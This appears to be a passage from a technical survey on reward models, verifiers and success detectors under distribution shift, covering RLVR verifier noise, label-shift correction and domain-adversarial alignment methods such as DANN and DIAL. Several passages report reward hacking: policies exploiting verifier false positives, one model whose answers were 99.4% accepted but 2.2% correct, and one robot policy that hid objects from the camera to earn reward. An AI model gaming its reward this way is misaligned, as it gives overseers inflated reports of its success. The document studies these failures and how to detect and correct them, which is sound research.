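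Similar questions arise in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains language models using automatic verifiers that, for example, compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes these verifiers by J, their true-positive rate minus their false-positive rate. If J is positive, verifier errors mostly slow learning. If J is zero or negative, the policy stagnates or gets worse with more training. At the same J, false positives often do more damage than false negatives.

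The formula for estimating the success rate can also correct individual rewards. Replacing each verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with (r − 0.05)/0.85 gives successes an average reward of 1 and failures an average of 0. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives a correction for reward noise that makes the policy gradient unbiased for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, and approximately unbiased for GRPO itself. The correction has little effect when every prompt has the same error rates, because both algorithms subtract the average reward of a group of responses, which cancels the 0.05, and dividing by 0.85 only makes the steps larger. It is more useful when error rates differ between prompts or tasks, but then developers need to know the rates for each one.

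*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training can tolerate some noise, based on coding experiments that compare controlled and realistic verifier errors with a noise-free baseline. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies systematic errors, in which the verifier consistently misjudges certain kinds of answer. Depending on the pattern of errors, learning was delayed, leveled off early or collapsed, and neither the overall error rate nor J predicted which. A policy can exploit systematic errors, unlike random ones, by learning to produce the kind of answer that the verifier always accepts.

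### When the policy changes the failures

Label shift requires failures to keep looking the same, but training on the detector's reward makes some failures more common than others. For example, if a flagged attempt earns a reward of 1 and the KL coefficient β is 0.4, the optimal policy makes flagged attempts about 12 times as common relative to unflagged ones. This applies to failures too, so the false-positive rate rises from 0.05 to 0.39 without any change to the detector. (The true-positive rate also rises, from 0.90 to 0.99.)

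Now suppose that the true success rate is 30%, the false-positive rate has risen to 0.40, and the true-positive rate is still 0.90. The detector flags 0.90 · 30% + 0.40 · 70% = 55% of attempts as successes, and the formula gives a success rate of (0.55 − 0.05)/0.85 = 59%, almost twice the true rate. Correcting the detector's odds for 59% success would raise the reward of the failures it misclassifies as successes.

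| | Only the success rate changed | Failures changed too |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 59% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Flagged attempts | 55% | 55% |
| Successes among flagged attempts | 96% | 49% |
| Successes among unflagged attempts | 13% | 7% |

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable. The verifier's output depends on the response, and the training record never shows whether an accepted response is actually correct. The record is therefore the same whether all accepted responses are correct or many are wrong, so no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases. This is consistent with the result of Lipton and colleagues, who get an answer by assuming that the error rates have stayed the same.

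Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They then audited accepted answers for correctness and updated the model to make the errors they found less likely. They removed the part of this update that would have changed the acceptance rate, so that correct answers would replace the errors. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of test answers were correct, compared with 97.2% when they audited all of them. The task made cheating unusually easy, and a quarter of all accepted answers is a lot to audit.

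Some errors can't be described by a fixed rate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier noise, lists four sources of error: the reference answers, the extraction of the model's answer, the check itself, and any access that lets the policy alter the verifier or its environment. Error rates measured before training provide little information about the last source.

### A few fresh labels

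Checking whether the failures have changed takes far fewer labels than training a new detector. In the example, a person could label ten randomly chosen attempts by the current policy that the detector flagged as successes. If only the success rate has changed, there is a 5% chance of finding two or more failures among them. If the false-positive rate has risen to 0.40, the chance is 99%. The person should have more information than the detector, such as the view from a second camera, because a failure that looks like a success in the detector's image may fool a person too.

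Labeling 50 flagged and 50 unflagged attempts also gives a direct estimate of the success rate, without assuming anything about what failures look like. The estimate is the flagged share times the success rate among flagged attempts, plus the unflagged share times the success rate among unflagged ones. For the second column of the table, it is 30%, with a standard error of about 4 points. If the labels agree with the label-shift estimate, developers can correct the odds. Otherwise, they need to retrain the detector on the new failures.

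Unlabeled attempts allow a weaker check of the label shift assumption. Under label shift, the histogram of the detector's scores on these attempts must be a mixture of the histograms for source successes and source failures. If no mixture fits, something other than the success rate has changed. A good fit is less informative, because failures that the policy has learned to make look like successes can get the same scores as real ones.

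### Earlier systems that updated the detector during training

Robot-learning researchers met this problem well before the current detectors, and several of their systems updated the detector as the policy changed. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which starts from examples of successful states and repeatedly retrains a classifier to distinguish them from states the current policy visits. If the policy reaches a failure state that the classifier labels a success, that state soon becomes a negative example. In a simulated task where a four-legged robot crawls to a goal, the final distance to the goal was 0.64 with VICE and 2.71 with a fixed classifier whose negatives came from a random policy. In an object-pushing task, the distances were 0.09 and 0.25.

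The weakness of this approach is that it also labels the policy's successes as negatives. If successes and failures look completely different and the classifier sees equal numbers of success examples and policy states, its best output for a success is 1/(1 + s), where s is the policy's success rate. This falls from 1 for a policy that never succeeds to 0.67 at a success rate of 50% and 0.5 at 100%. VICE partly allows for this by including the policy's action probabilities in the classifier, so in theory it can recover the correct success probability once training converges. VICE needed 500 to 10,000 success examples per task.

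Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced that number to 80 for a physical robot by asking a person for labels during training. At regular intervals, the system showed the person the state with the highest success score since the last query. Singh and colleagues also tried asking about the most uncertain states, but this worked less well. A policy exploits false positives, which are among the states with high scores. The table shows success rates over ten trials per task.

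| Task | Queries | VICE with queries | Queries only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Placing a book on a shelf | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

When Singh and colleagues combined the queries with VICE, only the "yes" answers helped, because VICE already treated every policy state as a negative. The "yes" answers added new kinds of success to the positive examples. Labels collected this way are good for training but can't be used to estimate the detector's precision, because the queried states are the highest-scoring ones, not a random sample of those the detector flagged.

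Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, addressed the mislabeled successes directly. They treated the policy's attempts as an unlabeled mixture with a share η of successes and 1 − η of failures. The loss on the failures can then be calculated without any labeled failures:

(1 − η) · (average loss on failures) = (average loss on all policy attempts) − η · (average loss on known successes)

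where every loss on the right is calculated as if the attempt were a failure. A deep network can push this difference below zero by memorizing the known successes, so Xu and Denil limited how far it could fall. In simulation, their method came close to expert performance at lifting an object. At stacking cubes it clearly beat the standard approach of treating all policy attempts as negatives, though it was still short of optimal.

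The share η is the success rate that the label-shift methods estimate. Xu and Denil noted that it should rise as the policy improves, but they kept it at 0.5 during training and left a better treatment to future work. In the lifting task, the classifier labeled everything a failure when η was lower and everything a success when it was higher. If successes and failures look completely different, a fixed η gives successes a score near 1 until the true success rate s passes η. After that, the score falls to η/s, which is 0.56 when η is 0.5 and s is 90%. A follow-up, *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), also fixed η at 0.5.

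Xu and Denil used the same idea to find states where an ordinary reward model is unreliable. They trained a second classifier with the reward model's training states as positives and the policy's states as unlabeled data, and they set the reward to zero wherever the classifier's output was 0.5 or less. This stopped the policy from earning reward by hiding the objects from the camera.

### Current vision-language detectors

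Newer detectors can judge many tasks from a video and an instruction, but their error rates are high and vary widely between settings. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing. If its error rates on successes and failures were equal, its positive verdicts would be right 77% of the time when half of the attempts succeed, but only 6% of the time when 2% do.

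No detector exceeded 0.60 balanced accuracy on assembly tasks that depend on precise contact. At 0.60, the true-positive rate is only 0.20 above the false-positive rate, so estimating the true success rate from the detector's outputs multiplies the sampling error by five. The false-positive rate also varies with the source of the attempts. Gemini 3 Flash labeled 60% of the failures as successes in a source containing only failures, while its balanced accuracy of 0.90 on another source implies a false-positive rate of at most 20% there. A confusion matrix measured in one laboratory may therefore be badly wrong in another, even before any policy has trained on the detector's reward.

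Navasardyan and colleagues were able to compare five detectors fine-tuned on robot failures with their original base models, and all five did worse than the base models. They also read the reasoning of one general-purpose model and found that it tended to predict success when the evidence was unclear. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised the balanced accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash by an average of 2.3 points.

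Another approach uses the learned model only to measure progress and a separate signal to determine success. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on pairs of images from 24 simulated tasks to predict which state has the higher reward. After temperature scaling, which divides all score differences by one fitted number, the calibration error was 0.043. A more flexible correction reduced it to 0.001. Both figures are for the probability that one state is better than another, not the probability of success, so the label-shift correction doesn't apply to them. They were also measured on new attempts at the training tasks. On an unfamiliar drawer-closing task, the share of pairs ranked correctly fell from 93% to 51%, partly because that task's true reward mostly takes two values.

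Krack and colleagues then trained policies from scratch on eight of the training tasks. The simulator supplied the true success reward, and the learned score φ added a shaping term at each step:

γ · φ(next state) − φ(current state)

When these terms are summed with the usual discounting, the intermediate scores cancel and only the scores of the first and last states remain. A policy that enters an overrated state gains reward but loses it on leaving, so in theory shaping doesn't change which policy is best. This guarantee doesn't strictly hold here, because images can hide part of the state. Most of the tasks could be solved only with the learned shaping or the simulator's detailed reward. A few, such as closing a window, could be solved with the success signal alone, and the assembly task wasn't solved with any of the rewards. On a physical robot, the success signal usually has to come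 from a detector, and shaping doesn't protect against that detector's false positives.

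## Adversarial alignment of source and target representations

Label-shift correction works when successes and failures each look the same in source and target, but often they don't. A good answer in Korean shares almost no words with a good answer in English, and a gear insertion filmed from behind looks little like one filmed from the front. Importance weighting can't help in these cases either, because no labeled example resembles the target. Adversarial alignment instead trains a network to turn source and target inputs into features with the same distribution, in the hope that a reward learned from the source features will also be right on the target.

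### Gradient reversal

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the standard method, known as DANN. The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a vector of numbers, a label predictor turns the vector into a label, and a domain classifier uses the same vector to guess whether the input came from the source or the target. The three parts compete over one quantity:

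label loss on source inputs − λ · (domain loss on source and target inputs)

The feature extractor and the label predictor minimize it. The domain classifier maximizes it, which amounts to minimizing its own loss. The constant λ sets the price of features that reveal the domain. One training step works like this:

1. The feature extractor processes some labeled source inputs and some unlabeled target inputs.
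2. The label predictor computes its loss on the source inputs, and the domain classifier computes its loss on both kinds.
3. The label predictor and the domain classifier each take a step that lowers their own loss.
4. The feature extractor takes a step that lowers the label loss but raises the domain loss.

Ordinary training software lowers every loss, so step 4 needs a workaround. Ganin and colleagues put a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass. If a parameter's label gradient is 0.3 and its domain gradient is 0.5, the feature extractor uses 0.3 − 0.5λ, where λ is the weight on the domain gradient. At λ = 0.1 this is 0.25, so the labels still determine the direction of the step. At λ = 1 it is −0.2, so the step helps hide the domain but moves the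 parameter the wrong way for predicting the labels. After training, developers discard the domain classifier.

In a small demonstration, the source data formed two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class, and the target data was the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the target points, while DANN classified all of them correctly.

### The Wasserstein version

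A domain classifier that separates source from target too well stops being useful for training the feature extractor. If it assigns a source input a 0.9999 probability of coming from the source, the gradient at its output is only 0.0001, so the features barely change. This is most likely at the start of training, when source and target features are furthest apart.

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, replaced the classifier's loss with the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that the source features would have to move to take on the target distribution. If the target features are the source features shifted by three units, the distance is 3. An equivalent definition is easier to train with:

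distance = largest value of (average of f over source features − average of f over target features)

where f can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. A second network, the critic, learns f. Shen and colleagues keep its slope under control with a penalty of (slope − 1)², measured at source features, at target features and at random points on the lines between them. They train the critic for several steps, then update the feature extractor to reduce the distance. Because the critic's slope stays near 1, the feature extractor gets a useful gradient even when source and target are far apart.

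On 12 transfers between categories of product reviews, average accuracy was 77.8% without adaptation, 80.7% with DANN and 82.4% with the Wasserstein critic. On 12 transfers between sets of object photographs, the corresponding averages were 85.4%, 87.7% and 92.7%. Simpler methods without a competing network came close to the Wasserstein critic. Matching the covariances of the features gave 82.2% on reviews, and matching their means under a kernel gave 92.0% on photographs. Shen and colleagues searched over many settings and reported the best result for each method, so they probably used target labels to choose the settings.

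### The term that unlabeled data cannot measure

The theory behind these methods comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any predictor h in a chosen class, and apart from a sampling term that shrinks as unlabeled data accumulate,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ · divergence + joint error

Labeled source data measure the first term.

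The divergence is twice the largest difference between how often two predictors from the class disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. If two predictors disagree on 2% of source inputs but 30% of target inputs, half the divergence is at least 0.28. Source labels barely distinguish these two predictors, yet at least one of them must be wrong on many target inputs. Unlabeled data are enough to estimate this term, because disagreement between two predictors does not depend on the right answer. In practice, developers train a domain classifier and convert its error rate e into a distance of 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 1.8 when it errs 5% of the time.

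The joint error is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single predictor in the class can achieve. If it is large, no predictor does well in both domains, and source labels are a poor guide to the target. Measuring it requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues assume that it is small, which is often reasonable for a fixed set of inputs. The assumption is riskier when the features are also being trained, because the predictors can then use only the learned features. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls the joint error of these predictors the adaptability error of a representation. Training can raise this error without changing the losses that developers observe.

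*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are good. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are good. A predictor that calls everything between −½ and 1½ good is right in both domains, so the joint error is 0. Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and no domain classifier can do better than guessing. But the good source inputs are now in the upper half of the interval and the good target inputs are in the lower half. Any predictor that is right about a feature value in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a predictor with no source error gets every target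 input wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that replaces the joint error with the difference between the source and target labeling rules. This bound is easier to interpret, but measuring that difference also requires target labels.

### DIAL's two heads

Wu and Choudhury (2025) applied the Wasserstein version to preference models in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. Their method, DIAL, starts from Gemma-2b, a small open language model, and replaces its output layer with two heads. Both heads take the model's 2,048-number embedding of a prompt and response as input. The reward head is a single linear layer that outputs a score, and the critic head is a small network that outputs a number used to estimate the Wasserstein distance.

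DIAL needs labeled preference pairs from the source and unlabeled prompts and responses from the target. Besides the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the source pairs, called the preference loss below, it uses two others:

domain loss = average critic output on source responses − average critic output on target responses

critic loss = −(domain loss) + slope penalty

The training loop repeats these steps:

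1. Draw a batch of labeled source pairs and unlabeled target examples, usually four of each.
2. Freeze the language model and train the critic to lower its loss, which widens the gap between its average outputs on source and target. The critic gets three updates for each update of the language model.
3. Freeze the critic and train the language model to narrow that gap.
4. Train the language model and the reward head to lower the preference loss on the source pairs.

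The domain loss has a weight of 0.01, so the pressure toward invariance is fairly mild. Wu and Choudhury train a low-rank adapter, a small set of added parameters, instead of the whole language model. Every experiment took less than 24 hours on one GPU.

Plots of the embeddings suggest how DIAL helps. With training on the English source data alone, preferred and rejected English responses separate, but the Korean ones stay mixed. With DIAL, the preferred Korean responses group with the preferred English ones, and the rejected responses in both languages form a second group. The domain loss would be just as low if the two Korean groups were swapped, so the correct pairing presumably comes from the pretrained model, which already places a sentence near its translation.

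### Four transfers

DIAL improved on source training in all four of Wu and Choudhury's tests. The table gives average accuracy for the first three tests and rank correlation with human grades for the fourth, on essays. The last two columns show results for oracles, which are reward models that also had labels for the target data.

| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels | Source and target labels |
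|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 | 0.679 |
| Formal to informal posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 | 0.733 |
| Ten labeled pairs to the full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.999 | not tested |
| Argument fragments to full essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 | 0.857 |

The first test used questions and answers from three Reddit forums, with machine translations as the target. DIAL beat source training in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language. The largest gain was from 0.60 to 0.68, on legal advice in Korean, and the exception was a drop from 0.68 to 0.67. When Wu and Choudhury fixed the total amount of data for legal advice in Korean, accuracy peaked with about 40% unlabeled target data and 60% labeled source data.

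On average, DIAL did as well as training on target labels. But those labels were the original English labels attached to translated posts, so anyone with the same translation program could have produced them without Korean annotators. Training on both the English pairs and their labeled translations is much simpler than DIAL and did better, reaching 0.679. Alignment would be more useful for posts written in Korean, which have no English original. But these are also harder to align than translated posts, which each have an exact English counterpart, so that a perfect match between the two domains exists.

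The second test has a similar design. A language model rewrote the posts in formal English to make the source data, and the original posts were the target. DIAL closed slightly more than half of the gap between training on source data and training on target labels.

In the third test, source and target came from the same distribution, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, but only ten pairs had labels. DIAL also used about 130,000 unlabeled examples. The results depended on which ten pairs were labeled. Accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.97 for one set and from 0.85 to 0.94 for another, but for the third it went from 0.82 to 0.85 with a standard error of 0.04. The oracle was right 99.9% of the time, so safe and unsafe responses must form two very distinct groups. The unlabeled examples show where these groups lie, and ten labels are nearly enough to tell which is which, but real preference data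 rarely divide this clearly.

The essay test comes closest to testing a common hope for reward models, that labels on easy examples will transfer to hard ones. The source was fragments of student essays, about 10 to 100 words long, and the target was whole essays of 200 to 600 words. DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap to the oracle. A baseline that used no target data, but also trained the model to generate the preferred source responses, had a higher rank correlation than DIAL (0.562 against 0.556) but a lower linear correlation (0.567 against 0.577). These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the unlabeled essays gave no clear benefit over a simpler regularizer.

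### Who chose the checkpoints

A developer with no target labels has to decide when to stop training without knowing the target accuracy. This matters for adversarial methods because their target accuracy can peak early. When Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to transfer digit recognition between datasets, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving.

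Wu and Choudhury evaluated their models every 1,000 steps and at the end of each epoch, but they do not say how they chose the checkpoint they reported. Their essay results come from a validation set of 1,000 labeled target essays, not a separate test set. They also changed settings between tasks, giving DIAL a weight decay of 0.01 for informal posts and a lower learning rate for the ten-label test because they found that these helped stability. Target labels may therefore have influenced the choice of both checkpoints and settings.

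It is hard to tell how much this would matter. On legal advice, a DIAL run had about 15 evaluations, while a source-only run, which used larger batches, had about nine. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.66 is 1.5 points. If both methods reported their best evaluation, sampling error over six extra evaluations would add less than half a point to DIAL's result, compared with an average gain of four points. DIAL's advantage would be larger if its accuracy also varies more during training, as the accuracy of adversarial methods tends to. Reporting the final checkpoint, or one chosen by source accuracy, would settle the question.

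### The odd-one-out test and its shortcut

Wu and Choudhury designed another test in which a rule that works on the source data fails on the target data. Each prompt lists five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the reward model has to give the highest score to the odd one out. If every training list contains four desserts, the rule "anything but a dessert" is always right, but it doesn't identify the odd one out in lists with four fruits. Across all 20 combinations of source and target category, average accuracy was 0.318 with source training and 0.559 with DIAL, compared with 0.2 for guessing. DIAL was better in every combination, though its accuracy ranged from 0.39 to 0.76.

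The unlabeled lists help because a rule about desserts depends on features that differ between the domains, and the domain loss penalizes those features. The relation between an item and the rest of its list is the same in both domains.

Invariance does not always favor the right rule, and Wu and Choudhury themselves give a counterexample. Suppose the task is to pick the odd one out, and the source lists contain four fruits and a vegetable while the target lists contain four vegetables and a fruit. DIAL could align fruits with vegetables while still learning the rule "not a fruit". The failure is worst when the data contain one right and one wrong answer for each list, as ordinary preference pairs do. Half of the answers in each domain are then fruits and half are vegetables. A feature that records only whether an answer is a fruit therefore has the same distribution in both domains, and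 the domain loss is zero. The preference loss can also approach zero, because the rule "not a fruit" is right on every source pair, even though it is wrong on every target pair.

This is the number-line example with food in place of intervals, and the joint error of that feature is 1. Wu and Choudhury suggest using more varied target data, which should help here. If the target also included lists of desserts and sauces, the fruit feature would no longer have the same distribution in both domains.

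### DIAL's error bound

Wu and Choudhury support their method with a theorem that has no third term:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · W

Here K is the steepest slope of the reward model, and W is the Wasserstein distance between source and target. The error on a pair is σ(r(worse) − r(better)), the probability the reward model assigns to the worse response being preferred. The paper concludes that DIAL bounds the target error by minimizing the two terms on the right.

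One problem is that W in the theorem is the distance between the source and target distributions of prompts and responses, not between the distributions of their embeddings. Training changes how the model represents Korean text, but it can't move the text itself closer to the English text. DIAL therefore reduces a different distance from the one in the bound.

The proof also has a gap. It replaces σ(r(worse) − r(better)) with σ(r(first) − r(second)), where "first" and "second" are positions in the pair. The new expression changes smoothly with the responses, as the proof requires, but it depends only on the reward model and not on which response is better. The true error can jump when a small change in the responses reverses which one is better.

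A small example contradicts the theorem. Let each response be a point on a line, and let the reward model's score be five times its position, so that K = 5. The source has one pair, at 0 and 1, and the response at 1 is better. The target has one pair, at 0.01 and 1.01, and the response at 0.01 is better. The source error is 0.7% and W is 0.01, so under the theorem the target error should be at most 3.2%, but it is actually 99.3%.

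Shen and colleagues avoid this problem because their bound keeps the joint error. A correct guarantee for DIAL would need that term too. The guarantee could then use the distance between embeddings, which training does reduce, but the joint error would depend on the embeddings, and nobody could check it without target labels. The experiments are still evidence that DIAL helps on the transfers tested, but the gap in the proof means there is no general guarantee.

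### When the share of good responses changes

Even a sensible alignment fails if good responses are much more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose half of the source responses are good, but only a tenth of the target responses are. A predictor with no source error labels half of the source responses good. If the features are perfectly aligned, they have the same distribution in both domains, so the predictor also labels half of the target responses good. Only a tenth of them are, so it mislabels at least 40% of the target responses.

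The same count works when the alignment and the source predictions are imperfect:

source error + target error ≥ difference in the share of good responses − remaining difference between the feature distributions

where the last term is the largest gap in probability that the two domains give to any set of features. Zhao and colleagues prove a related limit using the Jensen-Shannon distance, an information-theoretic measure. It is looser in this example, where it only guarantees a target error of about 15%. Either way, better alignment makes the problem worse. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that pursue invariance and low source error "fundamentally flawed" when the label shares differ.

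That paper proposes aligning source and target features within each class. It assumes that features can have the same distribution within each class in both domains, which it calls generalized label shift. In the example, developers would reduce the weight on good source responses until they make up a tenth of the total, then align the features. They would have to estimate the share of good responses in the target data, as in label-shift correction, and a wrong estimate would distort the features.

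This difficulty mostly did not arise in DIAL's experiments. Preference pairs contain one better and one worse response, and the unlabeled target responses apparently came from similar pairs, so the share of better responses was about the same in both domains. In the odd-one-out test, one answer in five was right for every category. These results therefore provide little evidence about targets whose share of good responses differs from the source's.

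### Aligning to a policy that is improving

A policy in training is such a target. If half of the labeled responses are good and the policy improves until 90% of its responses are good, a reward model with perfectly aligned representations and no source error will still score at least 40% of the policy's responses as bad when they are good. If the policy instead learns to exploit the reward model until only 10% of its responses are good, at least 40% of its responses will be bad ones that the reward model scores as good.

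DIAL's reward is a linear function of the embedding, so if the embeddings of the policy's responses have exactly the same distribution as those of the labeled responses, the rewards do too. The policy's average reward would then equal the source average no matter how much better or worse the policy became. For a success detector, this would make the reported success rate meaningless.

The effect on a preference model is less direct. Best-of-n selection and GRPO use only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt, and alignment can preserve these if it lowers all the scores together. But matching the whole distribution also requires the target scores to have the same spread as the source scores. If nearly all of the policy's responses are good, alignment has to push many of them toward the features of bad source responses, and unlabeled data don't determine which ones. The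 policy could then learn to avoid some harmless style.

Wu and Choudhury tried DIAL during policy training in one small experiment. They used 227 prompts from XSTest, a set of questions, some of which a language model should answer and others it should refuse. Many sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a Python process. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter model, and a larger language model judged whether it had complied. After each epoch of PPO, they sampled one response per prompt from the current policy. They then ran another round of DIAL with these responses as the unlabeled target and the original preference pairs as the source.

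Over three runs, the policies trained with DIAL improved faster than those trained with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. This is encouraging because it tests the policy and not just the reward model's accuracy. However, the DIAL reward model also received more training on the source labels in every round, and no run had the same extra training without the critic. The OCRM experiments have a similar weakness, since they had no run that retrained with equal weights. The small weight on the domain loss allows the policy's responses to keep a different distribution, which may be why the share of good responses caused no visible problem.

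Eight years earlier, the robotics researchers Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever had used an adversarial domain loss to learn a reward in *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2017). They trained simulated agents from videos of an expert seen from another camera angle or with different colors. One classifier learned to tell expert behavior from other behavior, and its output was the agent's reward. A domain classifier behind a gradient reversal layer discouraged features that revealed which version of the scene an image came from.

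The training data included both expert and non-expert behavior in the expert's scene. With only expert behavior from that scene, the reward could have depended on the background color, which every expert image would have shared. The reward classifier also received a second image from four steps later, since a single image often doesn't show whether the agent is making progress.

The method learned reasonable policies for moving a point to a target, reaching with a two-jointed arm, and balancing a pendulum. On all three tasks, it needed the domain loss to perform well. Training was unstable at first, which Stadie and colleagues attribute to the effect of the domain loss on the learned reward. The agent's early attempts contain almost no expert behavior, and the change in that share during training may also have contributed. Setting λ too high destroyed information that the reward needed. The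 method failed on the pendulum when the camera angle changed, because the invariant features retained too little information, so the reported experiment changed only the pendulum's color.

### Aligning whole lists

DIAL's critic receives one response at a time, but a preference label compares two responses to the same prompt. In *Learning List-Level Domain-Invariant Representations for Ranking*, Xian, Zhuang and colleagues (2022) call this one-at-a-time approach item-level alignment and propose aligning whole lists instead. They study search, where a list contains the documents retrieved for one query, but a preference pair is also a list, containing two responses to one prompt.

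Suppose that responses have a feature with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, where higher is better. In the source, half of the prompts have responses with the values 1 and 2, and the other half have 3 and 4. In the target, the pairs are 1 and 3, or 2 and 4. Each value makes up a quarter of the responses in both domains, so item-level alignment is already perfect. Now consider this reward model:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
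|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

It ranks every source pair correctly and every target pair incorrectly. The joint error is zero, because a model that scores each response by its feature ranks the pairs correctly in both domains. The failure comes from measuring the divergence on single responses. A domain classifier that received whole pairs would detect that 1 is never paired with 3 in the source.

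Xian and colleagues feed the features of an entire list to the domain classifier. The order of the items in a list is arbitrary, so they use a transformer without position information and average its outputs. A classifier that depended on the order would have to learn that rearranging a list doesn't change its meaning. They also prove what they describe as the first domain-adaptation bound for ranking, which uses the distance between distributions of lists.

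In experiments on passage reranking and web search, list-level alignment did better than item-level alignment or no adaptation. In passage reranking, it also did better than a method that generates artificial queries for the target documents.

Lists may also suit reward models because a pair has one better and one worse response whether the policy is weak or strong, so the share of winners does not change as the policy improves. If the features represent only how the responses to a prompt differ, aligning pairs need not pull the policy's average quality back to the source level. The typical size of the difference can still change, for example when a policy starts to write nearly identical answers. List-level alignment also needs several responses to each target prompt, which are easy to sample from a language model but harder to collect from a robot. The bound of Xian and colleagues still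 contains a joint error, because a perfect match between lists could pair the better response in the target with the worse one in the source.

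## Invariance across labeled domains and keeping pretrained features

Adversarial alignment needs unlabeled inputs from the target domain. Developers often have none when they release a reward model, but they may have several labeled datasets from different annotation teams or robot operators. Comparing these datasets can reveal cues that predict the label well in one and badly in another. Such cues are likely to fail on an unseen target domain.

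### One predictor for every domain

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a training objective, known as IRM. IRM splits a model into features φ and a final predictor w that maps them to an output. Training minimizes the total loss over all labeled domains while requiring the same w to be the best possible predictor in each domain separately. With cross-entropy loss and no restriction on w, this means inputs with the same features must have the same label probabilities in every domain.

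The constraint is hard to enforce because checking it requires solving a separate training problem for each domain. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the model's output by a number w fixed at 1 and minimizes

sum over domains of: loss + λ · (slope of the loss with respect to w, at w = 1)²

If the slope isn't zero, scaling all the outputs up or down would lower that domain's loss, so the model is underconfident or overconfident there.

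Suppose two preference datasets, A and B, both favor the response with fewer errors in 75% of pairs. The longer response wins in 80% of pairs in A and 90% in B, and the two cues are independent once the winner is known. In the target, the longer response wins in only 10% of pairs. (These are the proportions in Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of digits, with shape in place of errors and color in place of length.)

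Ordinary training on equal amounts of A and B gives a response a reward advantage of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for having fewer errors and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for being longer. The model therefore prefers the longer response whenever the two cues conflict, so it is right in 85% of training pairs and 10% of target pairs. Reweighting the datasets doesn't help, because the longer response is preferred in at least 80% of pairs in any mixture of them.

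The best lead for length is 1.39 in A and 2.20 in B, so no single predictor that uses length is optimal in both. The best lead for fewer errors is 1.10 in both. Exact IRM therefore drops length, and the resulting model is right in 75% of pairs in A, B and the target. IRMv1 drops length only if λ is above about 62, because doing so raises the total loss by 0.42, while the penalty on the ordinary model is only 0.0067.

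IRM can't remove the length cue if the longer response wins in 85% of pairs in both datasets, because length then looks as stable as a real sign of quality. Splitting one dataset at random creates this problem. IRM can also discard a useful cue. If annotators care less about errors in dataset B, the response with fewer errors might win in only 65% of pairs there. Neither cue then satisfies the constraint, so IRM discards both.

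Matching feature distributions, as DIAL does, is a different requirement. The order of the responses is arbitrary, so the first response is longer in half the pairs in both A and B. A domain classifier given only this cue could not tell the datasets apart, so alignment would not penalize it. But if errors are common in A and rare in B, alignment would penalize a feature that counts errors, even though fewer errors are better in both.

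### How many domains, and how reliable

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training domains extends to all valid domains if there are more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training domains, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent directions that the features keep. For features that keep half the directions of a 2,048-number embedding, that threshold is 1,026 domains. This is a sufficient condition, and two or three domains were often enough in their experiments. They had no equivalent theorem for nonlinear networks.

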